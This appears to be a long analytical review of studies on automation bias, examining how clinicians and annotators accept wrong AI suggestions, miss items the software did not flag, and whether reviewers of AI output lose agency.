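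The classifiers were also more confident in mistakes that agreed with the tool than in correct answers that contradicted it, probably because agreement with software feels like a second opinion. A project that rechecks only the items its reviewers were unsure about would tend to miss these mistakes.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta et al., 2025) reports a similar mismatch between accuracy and confidence. In the study, 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students classified 21 photographs of eardrums as showing a normal ear, an acute infection or fluid behind the eardrum. They then diagnosed the same photographs in a new order, this time beside probabilities from an invented AI that favoured the wrong diagnosis for three photographs. On those three, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%, while average confidence stayed at 3.2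 out of 6.

On the three photographs with wrong advice, 54% of the answers that were right the first time were wrong the second time. The AI did not cause every change, because people change some answers when they see a difficult image twice. On the other 18 photographs, 9% of the right first answers became wrong even though the AI's advice was right. But such wavering should also turn many wrong answers into right ones. On those three photographs, only 10% of the wrong first answers became right, and most changes were from right to wrong.

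Radiologists in a mammography experiment were also very inaccurate when the suggestion they saw was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested the right category for each of the first ten mammograms and a wrong one for 12 of the next 40.

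When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. The radiologists were not just copying the AI, since they rejected about one in five of its correct suggestions.

Part of this gap might come from the images, because the figures compare different mammograms rather than the same ones with and without the AI, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder. An accuracy of 19.8% also does not mean that radiologists accepted 80.2% of the wrong suggestions, because they could reject a suggested category and choose another wrong one. An AI that gets ten cases in a row right and then three in ten wrong is probably unlike the products that hospitals use.

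### Advice from a language model

An LLM's reasons for a diagnosis might help a physician to check it, or might make a mistake more persuasive. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

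The researchers gave half of the physicians recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. These physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original recommendations. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was twice the overall difference, or about 28 points on the reasoning score after adjustment. That is a large effect, given that reading the advice was optional. But all the physicians had the training and access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped or whether flawed advice was worse than none.

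All of these tasks were artificial, and people might take more care with a real patient. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites evidence from practice. Clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. They rejected the other three-quarters, so real patients may make people more careful, but some errors still get through.

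### Distrusting advice and accepting it anyway

Reviewers sometimes accept suggestions that they trust less on average. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject an AI's recommendations on 21 short fictional cases. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants also rated every recommendation on a seven-point scale that combined trust, transparency and willingness to act on it.

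Wrong recommendations scored about 0.8 points lower than right ones, yet participants accepted half of them (374 of 748), compared with about five in six of the right ones. The effort of correcting cannot explain this result, because rejecting was as easy as accepting and nobody had to propose a better diagnosis. After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right, and they lost ten points for a wrong choice.

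Time pressure made no visible difference either. The half of participants who had 45 seconds per case accepted 51% of the wrong recommendations, and the half with no limit accepted 49%. The groups also saw different cases, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

Choudhury and colleagues caution that their averages do not establish that participants saw the errors and accepted them anyway. Some participants may have distrusted a recommendation and rejected it while others trusted and accepted it, which would produce the same averages. Many may also have been unable to recognize the errors, since most nurses do not diagnose patients as part of their job. The researchers recruited from a paid online panel and did not verify anyone's qualifications.

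*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes a similar pattern among physicians. When an LLM gave a biased answer, they tended to rate it neutrally or negatively, but their second diagnosis was often the same as their first or worse. Seeing the LLM's reasoning did not help. The estimates are extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the main odds ratio of about 6 to nearly 5,900. An unchanged diagnosis is also weak evidence of harm, because a physician who was wrong before seeing the LLM's answer may have learned nothing from it.

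### Editing a draft

When an LLM drafts a reply to a patient, the physician has to correct a whole text rather than a single answer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In trials in working clinics, clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending, so they do not appear to have accepted them blindly. Using the drafts did not reliably save time, though many clinicians felt that it reduced their burden.

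The studies commonly measured how much text clinicians changed and how long the messages were, but neither measure counts the mistakes that remain. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, one physician kept the first paragraph of a draft unchanged and added details about the patient to the second. In another case, a 103-word draft became a 59-word reply. Physicians can shorten a draft or make it more personal and still miss a factual error in a sentence they keep, so heavy editing does not rule out undercorrection. To measure undercorrection, researchers need to use drafts with known errors and count how many of those errors reach the patient.

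*For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such errors may be unusually easy to catch, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence and a clinician who dictated the note knows what it should contain. A wrong sentence from an LLM usually reads well, and the reviewer may have no memory of the facts to check it against.

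### Experts who keep their own answers

Some experts make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience to classify 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant. The dermatologists answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answers.

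Dermatologists rarely accepted the AI's wrong suggestions. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer 14% of the time (82 of 569 cases). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 10% of the time (139 of 1,384). The AI's advice therefore produced a net gain of 57 correct answers among more than 5,000, which matches the average improvement of 1% that Küper and colleagues report.

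These results are good evidence that experts do not always defer to software, but weaker evidence that they can tell good advice from bad. The dermatologists gave up a right answer for wrong advice 14% of the time, slightly more often than they gave up a wrong answer for right advice. They avoided bad advice mostly by rejecting advice in general. On a broader measure, Küper and colleagues found that people relied only very slightly more on right advice than on wrong advice (a standardised effect of 0.1).

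*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial with a similar outcome. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and physicians without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access either did not get the right answer from the model or did not believe it.

The dermatologists may have deferred much less than the radiologists in the mammography experiment because they answered before seeing the AI's answer. The radiologists had the AI's help as they made each rating, and they had just seen it get ten cases right. But answering first is not enough by itself to prevent deference. Hedman and colleagues' participants also answered first, and over half of their right answers became wrong after bad advice. They saw the photographs again in a shuffled order, though, and may not have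 remembered their first answers.

Knowledge is another likely reason. The Swedish participants were right only 64% of the time on their own, so they had cause to welcome help, whereas dermatologists judge skin lesions every day. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, found that AI assistance improved accuracy among clinicians at every level of training, but least among dermatologists.

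People can also accept many wrong suggestions and still do better with AI than without it, if the AI is right often enough. Overall accuracy in the eardrum study rose from 64% to 75% because the AI was right on 18 of the 21 photographs. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women in which radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do.

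Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. This is fair about the size of the harm, but there is stronger evidence that wrong advice increases errors. Both the document classifiers and the Swedish participants made more errors with wrong advice than with none. AI advice can improve accuracy overall and still increase errors for the patients whose cases the software gets wrong.

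### Experience, skill and attitude

In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography study, very experienced radiologists who were given wrong suggestions were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, who were also more easily drawn towards a more serious rating than the image justified. The experienced radiologists may have been better at resisting the suggestions, or simply better at reading those mammograms. The study can't separate these explanations because it compared right suggestions with wrong ones, and not with unaided reading.

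The eardrum study can separate these explanations because everyone first diagnosed the same photographs without help. The table gives accuracy on the three photographs the AI got wrong.

| Experience | Without AI | With wrong advice | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | −18 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | −16 |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | −15 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | −20 |

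The most experienced physicians were the most accurate at the end because they had been the most accurate at the start. Their accuracy fell by at least as much as anyone else's. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that, among physicians who were right at first, the less experienced were misled more often. Their ratios imply that about 47% of the most experienced physicians' initially right answers became wrong, compared with about 55% for physicians with up to five years' experience. With only three photographs and 34 people in the most experienced group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

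Other evidence on experience is mixed. Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, but the effect was tiny and applied to reliance on good advice as well as bad. Choudhury and colleagues found that the trust ratings of people with more than ten years' experience differed more between right and wrong recommendations. This analysis was exploratory and did not test whether the difference carried over to which recommendations they accepted.

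For catching wrong suggestions, being able to judge the particular item probably matters more than years in the job. In the same ten minutes or so of work, the crowdworkers caught swapped digits but missed broken rules. Choudhury and colleagues' participants distinguished less sharply between right and wrong advice on cases they found difficult. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify. General skill predicts this less well, as it did not visibly protect the MIT clinicians, and the physicians in Pakistan made errors despite their training in how to question an LLM.

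Beck and colleagues call attitudes towards AI the strongest predictor of performance. At least a week before the task, 1,230 of their workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who liked AI less caught more of the mistakes and were more accurate overall, though they also changed more of the correct suggestions. The pattern held after Beck and colleagues accounted for demographics and time spent. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like those who liked AI, so a typical group of crowdworkers may lean towards trusting it. Beck and colleagues also worry that AI researchers, who tend to view the technology favourably, will overlook errors when they check systems themselves, but the study did not test any researchers.

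The other studies fit this only in part. Dermatologists who were inclined to trust technology trusted and relied on the AI more. Nurses and physicians who wanted to use AI at work gave its recommendations higher trust ratings, but Choudhury and colleagues did not examine whether they accepted more of the wrong ones. In all three studies, participants already held their attitudes beforehand, so another trait, such as general carefulness, could explain both the attitude and the performance.

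The sceptics' advantage in accuracy also depends on how often the software is wrong. Four of the seven suggestions that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, so rejecting a suggestion was right more often than not. If only one suggestion in ten were wrong, sceptics who changed an extra 1% of the right suggestions would have to catch an extra 9% of the wrong ones to match everyone else's overall accuracy. With accurate software, the people who catch the most errors could therefore have the lowest overall accuracy.

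## Overlooking what the machine did not suggest

A wrong suggestion shows the reviewer where to check. When the software misses an item, the item looks like ordinary text and nothing prompts a check, so the reviewer has to start the search, choose where to look and decide when to stop. A reviewer could therefore correct every wrong suggestion in a note and still overlook everything the software missed.

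In the MIT experiment, people who saw suggestions marked fewer of the unsuggested items than the control group did. But Levy and colleagues found that once people had highlighted such an item, they labelled it about as quickly as they had labelled similar items in Stage 1, when they had no suggestions. The suggestions therefore seem to have changed how people searched, or what they thought worth marking, more than how they labelled the items they found.

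### Why people might miss unmarked items

There are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts a different pattern of misses.

| Explanation | What the reviewer does | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | looks mostly at the marked places | misses far from any mark |
| Early stopping | treats a page full of marks as nearly finished | a short search of the rest, with misses of every kind |
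| Inference | learns from the suggestions what counts as an item | misses of the kinds the software never suggests, even in text the reviewer has read |
| Time | spends the available time checking suggestions | more misses when there are more suggestions to check |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they call for different remedies. Asking reviewers to look again might help those who stopped early, though it would do little for those who read a phrase and decided it needed no annotation.

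Lack of time is the explanation that fits the MIT experiment worst. Based on the typical times Levy and colleagues report, reviewers saved about 2 seconds on each of some 290 correct suggestions and lost about 5 seconds on each of some 50 wrong labels. That would be a net saving of around five minutes over three notes, so checking suggestions probably did not use up the time they needed to search.

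Early stopping fits better, because the faster participants did not search the text until about three-quarters of the items already had a box. But it does not fully explain why compound terms were affected most. Compound terms are harder to spot, so a hasty scan would miss some of them, but it should miss plenty of simple terms too.

Attention to marked places explains the missed compound terms even less well. In a phrase like "decompensated CHF", the software probably marked "CHF", so reviewers were already looking at the right part of the page. Inference explains these misses easily, because reviewers could infer from the box that "decompensated" was not part of the item.

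The way people searched could have had the same effect. Some participants described checking the unmarked parts of the note. Even if they did this carefully, they would pass over a phrase with a box inside it, because it was already partly marked. This may explain why the participant who double-checked still had such a large drop in recall.

Recall on compound terms was 33 points lower with suggestions. If compound terms made up about half of the unsuggested items, this difference could explain the whole 16-point gap in recall on those items. If they were less common, people with suggestions must also have missed more of the other unsuggested items, most likely because they stopped looking early.

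### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

In breast screening, computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that might contain cancer, and the reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. A cancer that the software does not mark is much like an item in a clinical note that the AI did not suggest.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied what readers do when CAD fails. Twenty readers from three UK screening centres used CAD to judge 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The researchers chose cases so that the software had correctly marked only 10 of the cancers, marked the wrong place in 11 and marked nothing in 9.

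The readers did so badly that Alberdi and colleagues showed the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD, to find out whether the cases were simply hard. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| Cases | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 92% | 87% |
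| Healthy, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

Many of the cases were hard. After six experienced readers reviewed the cancers, Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. When those six cancers were excluded, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without it recalled 54%.

Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the gap may partly reflect a greater reluctance among the readers with CAD to recall anyone. These readers recalled fewer healthy women, and they also did worse on the correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped. But the gap was 25 points for unmarked cancers and 9 for correctly marked ones, so general reluctance probably does not explain all of the larger gap.

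Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks. They also have reason to believe that some readers noticed an abnormality, saw that the software had not marked it, and decided it was harmless. Such readers were using CAD to help with diagnosis, although its makers designed it only to help with detection.

Readers had some reason to rely on the absence of marks. All 20 had used the software in an earlier trial, where at most a quarter of the unmarked cases in any set were cancers. In the new set, a third were. Some readers did not seem to notice that the software was missing many more cancers. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. Five thought its marks were more useful because there were fewer distracting ones.

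The problem persists with modern AI systems. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader recalls) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

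The same people read the same images both times, so differences between groups cannot explain the fall. But everyone read without AI first, and they may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. That would account for some of the missed cancers. It would also explain why readers were more likely to clear a healthy woman when the AI had wrongly flagged her than when they read without AI (39% against 21%), which is odd if they were simply following its marks.

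*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a study in which three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, read 758 screening exams without AI and then with it. Half of the women had cancer. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed. They also recalled far fewer healthy women.

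Before any discussion between readers, the radiologists changed 168 exams from suspicious to clear and only six from clear to suspicious. About two-thirds of the 168 women were healthy, so most of these changes were correct. In 161 of the exams, the radiologist had rated the finding 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. They rarely dropped findings they had rated 4 or 5.

This pattern suggests that radiologists used the lack of a strong warning to settle their doubts. They could also have searched more hastily, which would also make them miss faint signs more readily than obvious ones. The average time for both readings of an exam fell from 21 seconds to 13, though this may be partly because the radiologists had seen the images before.

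### Where readers look

Eye-tracking can help show whether people fail to look at a cancer or look at it and dismiss it. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms. With AI, the radiologists spent longer looking at the area of the cancer (5.4 seconds against 4.4) and looked closely at less of the breast (9.5% of its area against 11.1%). Their total reading time hardly changed. AI marks can therefore draw attention away from the rest of an image, as the attention explanation predicts. The radiologists were still more accurate overall with AI, because looking harder at the right place helps when the software is usually right.

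On the cancers that the AI missed, readers in Taib and colleagues' study made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, uses the eye-tracking results to explain the missed cancers, writing that "the visual search itself contracted". But the fixation rate fell by only 6%, while sensitivity fell by nearly half. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided not to recall the patient. Checking whether each reader's gaze landed on the cancers they missed would be a better test.

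The same experiment gives the time explanation some support. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases without marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. Marks clearly take time to check, but this does not establish that they reduce the time spent searching, because readers had no time limit, as far as the reported design shows.

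Marks do not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around possible tumours. When a box was in the right place, the radiologists took about 5 seconds longer, and the share of the lungs they looked at rose by about 10 percentage points.

Twelve of the X-rays had a lesion but no box. Two of the radiologists found one or two more of these lesions in the session with boxes than in the session without. The third found two with boxes and eight without. This radiologist agreed with the software on 95% of all the X-rays and read them much faster than the others did. Three people are too few to establish a rule, but an average would have hidden that nearly all of the harm was in one radiologist's readings.

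### Topics missing from a language model's list

Inference matters more when people must decide on the categories themselves. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to list the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and transcripts it had already labelled. The other two worked unaided. The unaided pair finished with 27 topics and the assisted pair with 12.

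These totals exaggerate the difference. Individually, the unaided experts listed 14 and 21 topics, and the assisted experts listed 14 and 12. The unaided pair then kept every topic that either had listed, while the assisted pair cut their 20 distinct topics to 12. The counts are weak evidence because there were only two people on each side, and they may have read different transcripts.

The assisted pair mostly merged or removed topics from the LLM's list and seldom came up with their own. At first they questioned how general the LLM's labels were, but they grew more comfortable with them as they worked. This would be expected if they inferred from the list how broad a topic should be.

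All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these did not appear in any form on the LLM's list: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. The experts insisted on keeping policing and surveillance even though it covered only 6% of the first set of transcripts. Civil society advocacy covered 16%, so not all the missing topics were minor, although Choi and colleagues describe them as uncommon.

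In the next stage, the experts assigned topics from the final list to paragraphs in four new transcripts. Each expert annotated one transcript unaided and reviewed the LLM's assignments on another. Reviewing was more than twice as fast, at 225 words per minute compared with 96.

The experts also added fewer topics of their own when they reviewed the LLM's suggestions. Choi and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply that, for every 100 assignments the LLM made, experts added about 31 others when working unaided and about 19 when reviewing. The number was lower for reviewers on all four transcripts. Oversight may not explain the whole difference, because experts may have accepted an LLM topic similar to the one they would have chosen themselves.

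### When the gains outweigh the losses

Suggestions also help people find items that they would otherwise miss. In the MIT experiment, the median person in the control group marked 89% of the spans that the software correctly suggested to others, and people with suggestions kept 99% of them. This 10-point gain compares with a 16-point loss (from 74% to 58%) on unsuggested items.

Whether total recall rises or falls depends on coverage, the share of items for which the software offers a suggestion. If *c* is the coverage:

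change in recall = 10*c* − 16(1 − *c*) percentage points

At the experiment's 76% coverage, suggestions add 7.6 points to recall and take away 3.8, a net gain of just under 4 points. The gain and loss are equal when *c* is 0.16/0.26, or about 62%. Below that, suggestions lower recall. Agrawal and colleagues tested two real programs. MetaMap covered 64% of the spans, barely above the break-even point, and cTAKES covered 52%, well below it.

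The calculation is rough because the control group had only three people. The break-even coverage would be 50% with a loss of 10 points and about 69% with a loss of 22 points. The calculation also counts only spans, and it assumes that people keep a suggested span as often when its label is wrong as when it is correct.

The most doubtful assumption is that the loss stays the same at every level of coverage. As coverage rises, the page looks more finished and the remaining items become rarer. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, a professor at Harvard Medical School, as saying that readers of medical images miss a larger share of cases when disease is less common. The same could happen in a clinical note. Once three-quarters of the items have boxes, someone scanning for the rest comes across one only a quarter as often as they would with no boxes.

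Total recall could rise even if reviewers found none of the unsuggested items. The loss would then be 74 points, and the break-even coverage would still be only 88%. If the software covered 95% of the items, reviewers who added nothing would have higher total recall than people who annotated every note from scratch.

### Losses on the items that matter most

The formula gives every item the same value. Across the three notes in the MIT experiment, a gain of 4 points means a reviewer marks about 34 more of the suggested items and 17 fewer of the unsuggested ones. The extra 34 are mostly terms like "hypertension" that simple text matching can find without a clinician. The missing 17 include terms like "decompensated CHF", which a researcher would need to find patients whose heart failure had worsened. If missing an unsuggested item does twice as much harm as missing a suggested one, the gain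 disappears. The missing items would also be the most useful for training a new model.

Software misses some kinds of items more than others. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which AI and human readers had disagreed. The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that people missed. Small cancers are usually easier to treat, so finding them early is a main purpose of screening. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, the number of invasive cancers that the radiologists found fell from 134 to 119 for cancers of 15 mm or less, and from 134 to 128 for larger ones.

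AI can help readers overall even if it makes them much worse at finding the cancers it misses. Pesapane contrasts Taib and colleagues' results with a study published a week later, in which AI helped general radiologists find more cancers, and he attributes the difference to the people using the software. A simpler possible explanation is the share of cancers each AI marked. If an AI marked nine out of ten cancers and readers lost 32 points on the tenth, a gain of 4 points on each of the other nine would outweigh that loss. The AI in Taib and colleagues' experiment missed 14 of the 40 cancers because the researchers chose cases that included many of its mistakes.

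The large Swedish screening trial that found more cancers with AI is consistent with this, but it does not isolate the effect of marks. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software in that trial also decided which exams a second radiologist would read.

An average can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. The earlier CAD trial, in which 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the software, found no significant effect on how many cancers they recalled. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, a later analysis of the same data found that whether CAD helped or did harm depended on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case.

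## What it means to say that reviewers lose agency

In the MIT experiment, annotators who saw suggestions had slightly higher total recall than those who did not, yet Levy and colleagues concluded that the annotators who saw them had lost agency. That conclusion is about what the annotators did themselves, so higher recall does not refute it. Whether it is right depends on what "agency" means.

Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers, use the word "agency" loosely. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers from 1990 to 2022 and found an explicit definition of agency or autonomy in only 58. Some papers used the terms to mean carrying out an action oneself, some to mean making the decision, and some to mean feeling in control.

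### A working definition

Levy and colleagues do not define agency formally, but they use the word to describe annotators starting subtasks themselves, such as deciding that a phrase needs a label, and overriding the software when it is wrong.

The experiment can show a decline only in initiative, which it measured as unsuggested recall. The control group had no suggestions to override, so there is no baseline for overriding. The median person failed to override 17% of the wrong labels, but without a baseline this can't be called a decline. The claim that people lost agency therefore rests mainly on initiative.

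*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out 12 principles for software in which either the person or the program can start an action. Its example is LookOut, a program that read an open email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on this estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit. If it could not work out the day, it opened the calendar at the right week, because Horvitz preferred software to do less and get it right. The user could also start LookOut or dismiss it.

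Horvitz's rule was that a program should act when the expected value of acting is higher than that of waiting. If the user gains *b* from a right guess and loses *c* from a wrong one, the program should act when its probability of being right is above *c*/(*b* + *c*). In the MIT experiment, a correct suggestion saved about 2 seconds and a wrong one wasted about 5, so the threshold is 5/7, or 71%. About 85% of the suggested labels were right, so by this rule the software should have made the suggestions. But this calculation applies to each suggestion separately, so it leaves out any effect on the rest of the page, where people's initiative fell.

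Heer (2019), in *Agency plus automation*, argues for software that enriches people's intellectual work instead of replacing it. His earlier talk, *Agency + Automation* (2018), lists the loss of critical engagement and expertise among the risks of automation. It also lists risks of leaving people in control, because they make mistakes and give too much weight to whatever is in front of them. More agency is therefore not always better. The median person in the MIT control group, who worked unaided, missed 11% of the spans that the software correctly suggested to others.

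### Accuracy, trust, authority and the feeling of control

If an annotator accepts every suggestion in a note and every suggestion is right, her work is accurate, but we can't tell from it whether she would have overridden a mistake. She may have read each sentence and agreed with the label, or she may have clicked through without reading, and the finished note would be the same. We could see the difference only if a suggestion were wrong. An annotator can also exercise agency and make the data worse, for example by rejecting good suggestions, as the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study often did.

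Trust is a belief about how reliable the software is. Someone who rightly trusts the suggested labels can still search the rest of the page just as carefully, and people who distrust the software don't always override it. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, the nurses and physicians gave wrong recommendations lower ratings on average but still accepted half of them.

A reviewer can have formal authority, the right to make the final decision, without the means to use it. Suppose an interface lets an expert change or delete suggestions but not add items. She may sign off the note and take responsibility for it, but her unsuggested recall will be zero, the same as that of a reviewer who never looks for missing items. She has agency only over what the software suggested. Training her or reminding her to be thorough would not help, because the tool is the cause. A low score for initiative is therefore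 evidence about the annotator only if the annotator could have done otherwise.

The feeling of being in control is different again, because people can have it without being in control. Bennett and colleagues describe two papers in which electrical stimulation moved people's muscles before they could react to an event. People felt more strongly that they had acted themselves when the researchers delayed the stimulation slightly, even though it still came before their own reaction. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* cites a well-known rule of interface design based on the idea that users "strongly desire the sense that they are in charge". Bennett and colleagues warn that companies could exploit this by giving people a feeling of control while reducing their actual choices.

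An annotator's report of feeling in charge is therefore weak evidence of agency. A report of feeling rushed or led is also weak evidence of lost agency, since the annotator may still have found every item.

### The argument that agency fell

The case for a loss of agency in the MIT experiment has three premises:

1. The job includes finding items that the software did not suggest.
2. People who see suggestions find fewer of these items.
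3. They did not choose to do less.

If all three are true, people did less of their own work than they meant to, and in that sense their agency fell.

The first premise clearly holds in the MIT experiment, where participants were trained to add missing items and had a tool that allowed it. It also holds in breast screening, where a reader is responsible for any visible cancer, whether or not the software marks it. It does not hold, for example, when a project asks experts to check only the annotations in which the software has low confidence, because they can do the whole job without adding anything.

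The second premise has fairly good support. All but one of the people who saw suggestions found a smaller share of the unsuggested items than of similar items in Stage 1, although the size of the drop is uncertain. Levy and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.76 between people's scores on these items in the two stages, so those who found the most in Stage 1 still tended to find the most in Stage 2. The drop therefore does not seem to come from a few people giving up, since that would have changed the order more. Separate studies of mammogram readers also support the premise, because readers recalled fewer of the cancers that the software had not marked.

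The third premise is the hardest to establish, because it is about what people intended.

### Whether doing less was a choice

Reviewers can have good reason to do less. Suppose an expert has used a tool for months and knows that it almost never misses a drug in a medication list. She deliberately skips that section and spends the time on the physician's narrative. Her unsuggested recall in the medication list falls to zero, but she has not lost agency, because she decided where to put her effort and could explain why.

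The MIT participants may have done something similar. The suggestions covered most of the items, and the participants' hourly pay did not depend on how many of the remaining items they found. One participant, person B, found the marked sections "fairly comprehensive", which is a reason to search less. People also give up control in one situation to gain it in another. Bennett and colleagues cite users who blocked distracting websites to meet their longer-term goals, which few people would call a loss of agency.

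But unlike people who block a website, the MIT participants do not seem to have known what they were giving up. None of their published survey answers mentions doing less. Person A reported double-checking for missing items, yet found a far smaller share of them than in Stage 1. Person A was trying to be thorough and fell short by their own standard, so deliberate delegation does not explain that result well.

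Person B's case is less clear. If B searched less because the software seemed to have found nearly everything, B made a decision but based it on a mistake, since about a quarter of the items had no suggestion. B would have been relying on the software for items it had already missed. Whether to call this a loss of agency or a badly informed use of it is partly a question of wording, but the difference matters in practice because accurate information about the software's coverage could correct B's mistake but might not help A.

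People do sometimes notice that software is leading them. Levy and colleagues cite a study in which translators said they conformed to a machine's phrasing even when it did not match their usual style. Translators can compare the machine's sentence with the one they would have written, but an annotator who passes over a phrase has no such comparison to make, which may be why the MIT participants were less aware of the change.

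This reply to the delegation objection has limits. Levy and colleagues print only four answers about adding annotations, and they do not appear to have asked participants how much effort they had made. People also adjust their effort without noticing, as drivers do when a road is clear, and such adjustments can still be reasonable. Here, the adjustment would be reasonable if people searched less only when the software missed less. The mammogram readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study give reason to doubt that people do this, since some did not notice that the software was missing far more cancers than before.

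A better test would be to tell reviewers what share of the items the AI hadn't suggested they had missed, and then let them continue. Reviewers who had knowingly delegated to the AI, with a fair idea of how much they would miss, would carry on as before, while those who had meant to be thorough would search harder. Levy and colleagues suggest alerting annotators when they skip an item, to keep them engaged, and the same alerts could be used for this test.

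On the present evidence, the third premise is probably true of person A and uncertain for most of the others. It is fair to say that suggestions reduced initiative. The stronger claim, that people gave up agency without realising it, is plausible but depends on a few survey answers.

### Whether the suggestions changed the task

Unsuggested recall could also fall without annotators making less effort. If they inferred from the suggestions that the guidelines exclude descriptive words such as "decompensated", they could read every line carefully and still leave the full phrase unmarked.

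The mistake would be easy to make. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to decide whether a word is part of a concept or only describes it. Person B's remark also fits this explanation, because the marked sections would look comprehensive to someone who had taken the marks as the standard.

The participants' training is evidence against the idea that the suggestions changed their understanding of the task. They had practised with corrections and annotated three sections before they saw any pre-populated suggestions, so they had plenty of chances to learn that compound terms count, and a few suggested boxes should not have made them forget this. But recall fell much further on compound terms than overall, so a changed understanding could explain part of the loss.

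The annotators still searched for themselves, but if the suggestions influenced what they searched for, they lost some of their initiative. This need not be a fault, since people often learn annotation rules from examples. The problem is that these suggestions came from a program that matched text against a list of names, and nobody had chosen them to illustrate the rules.

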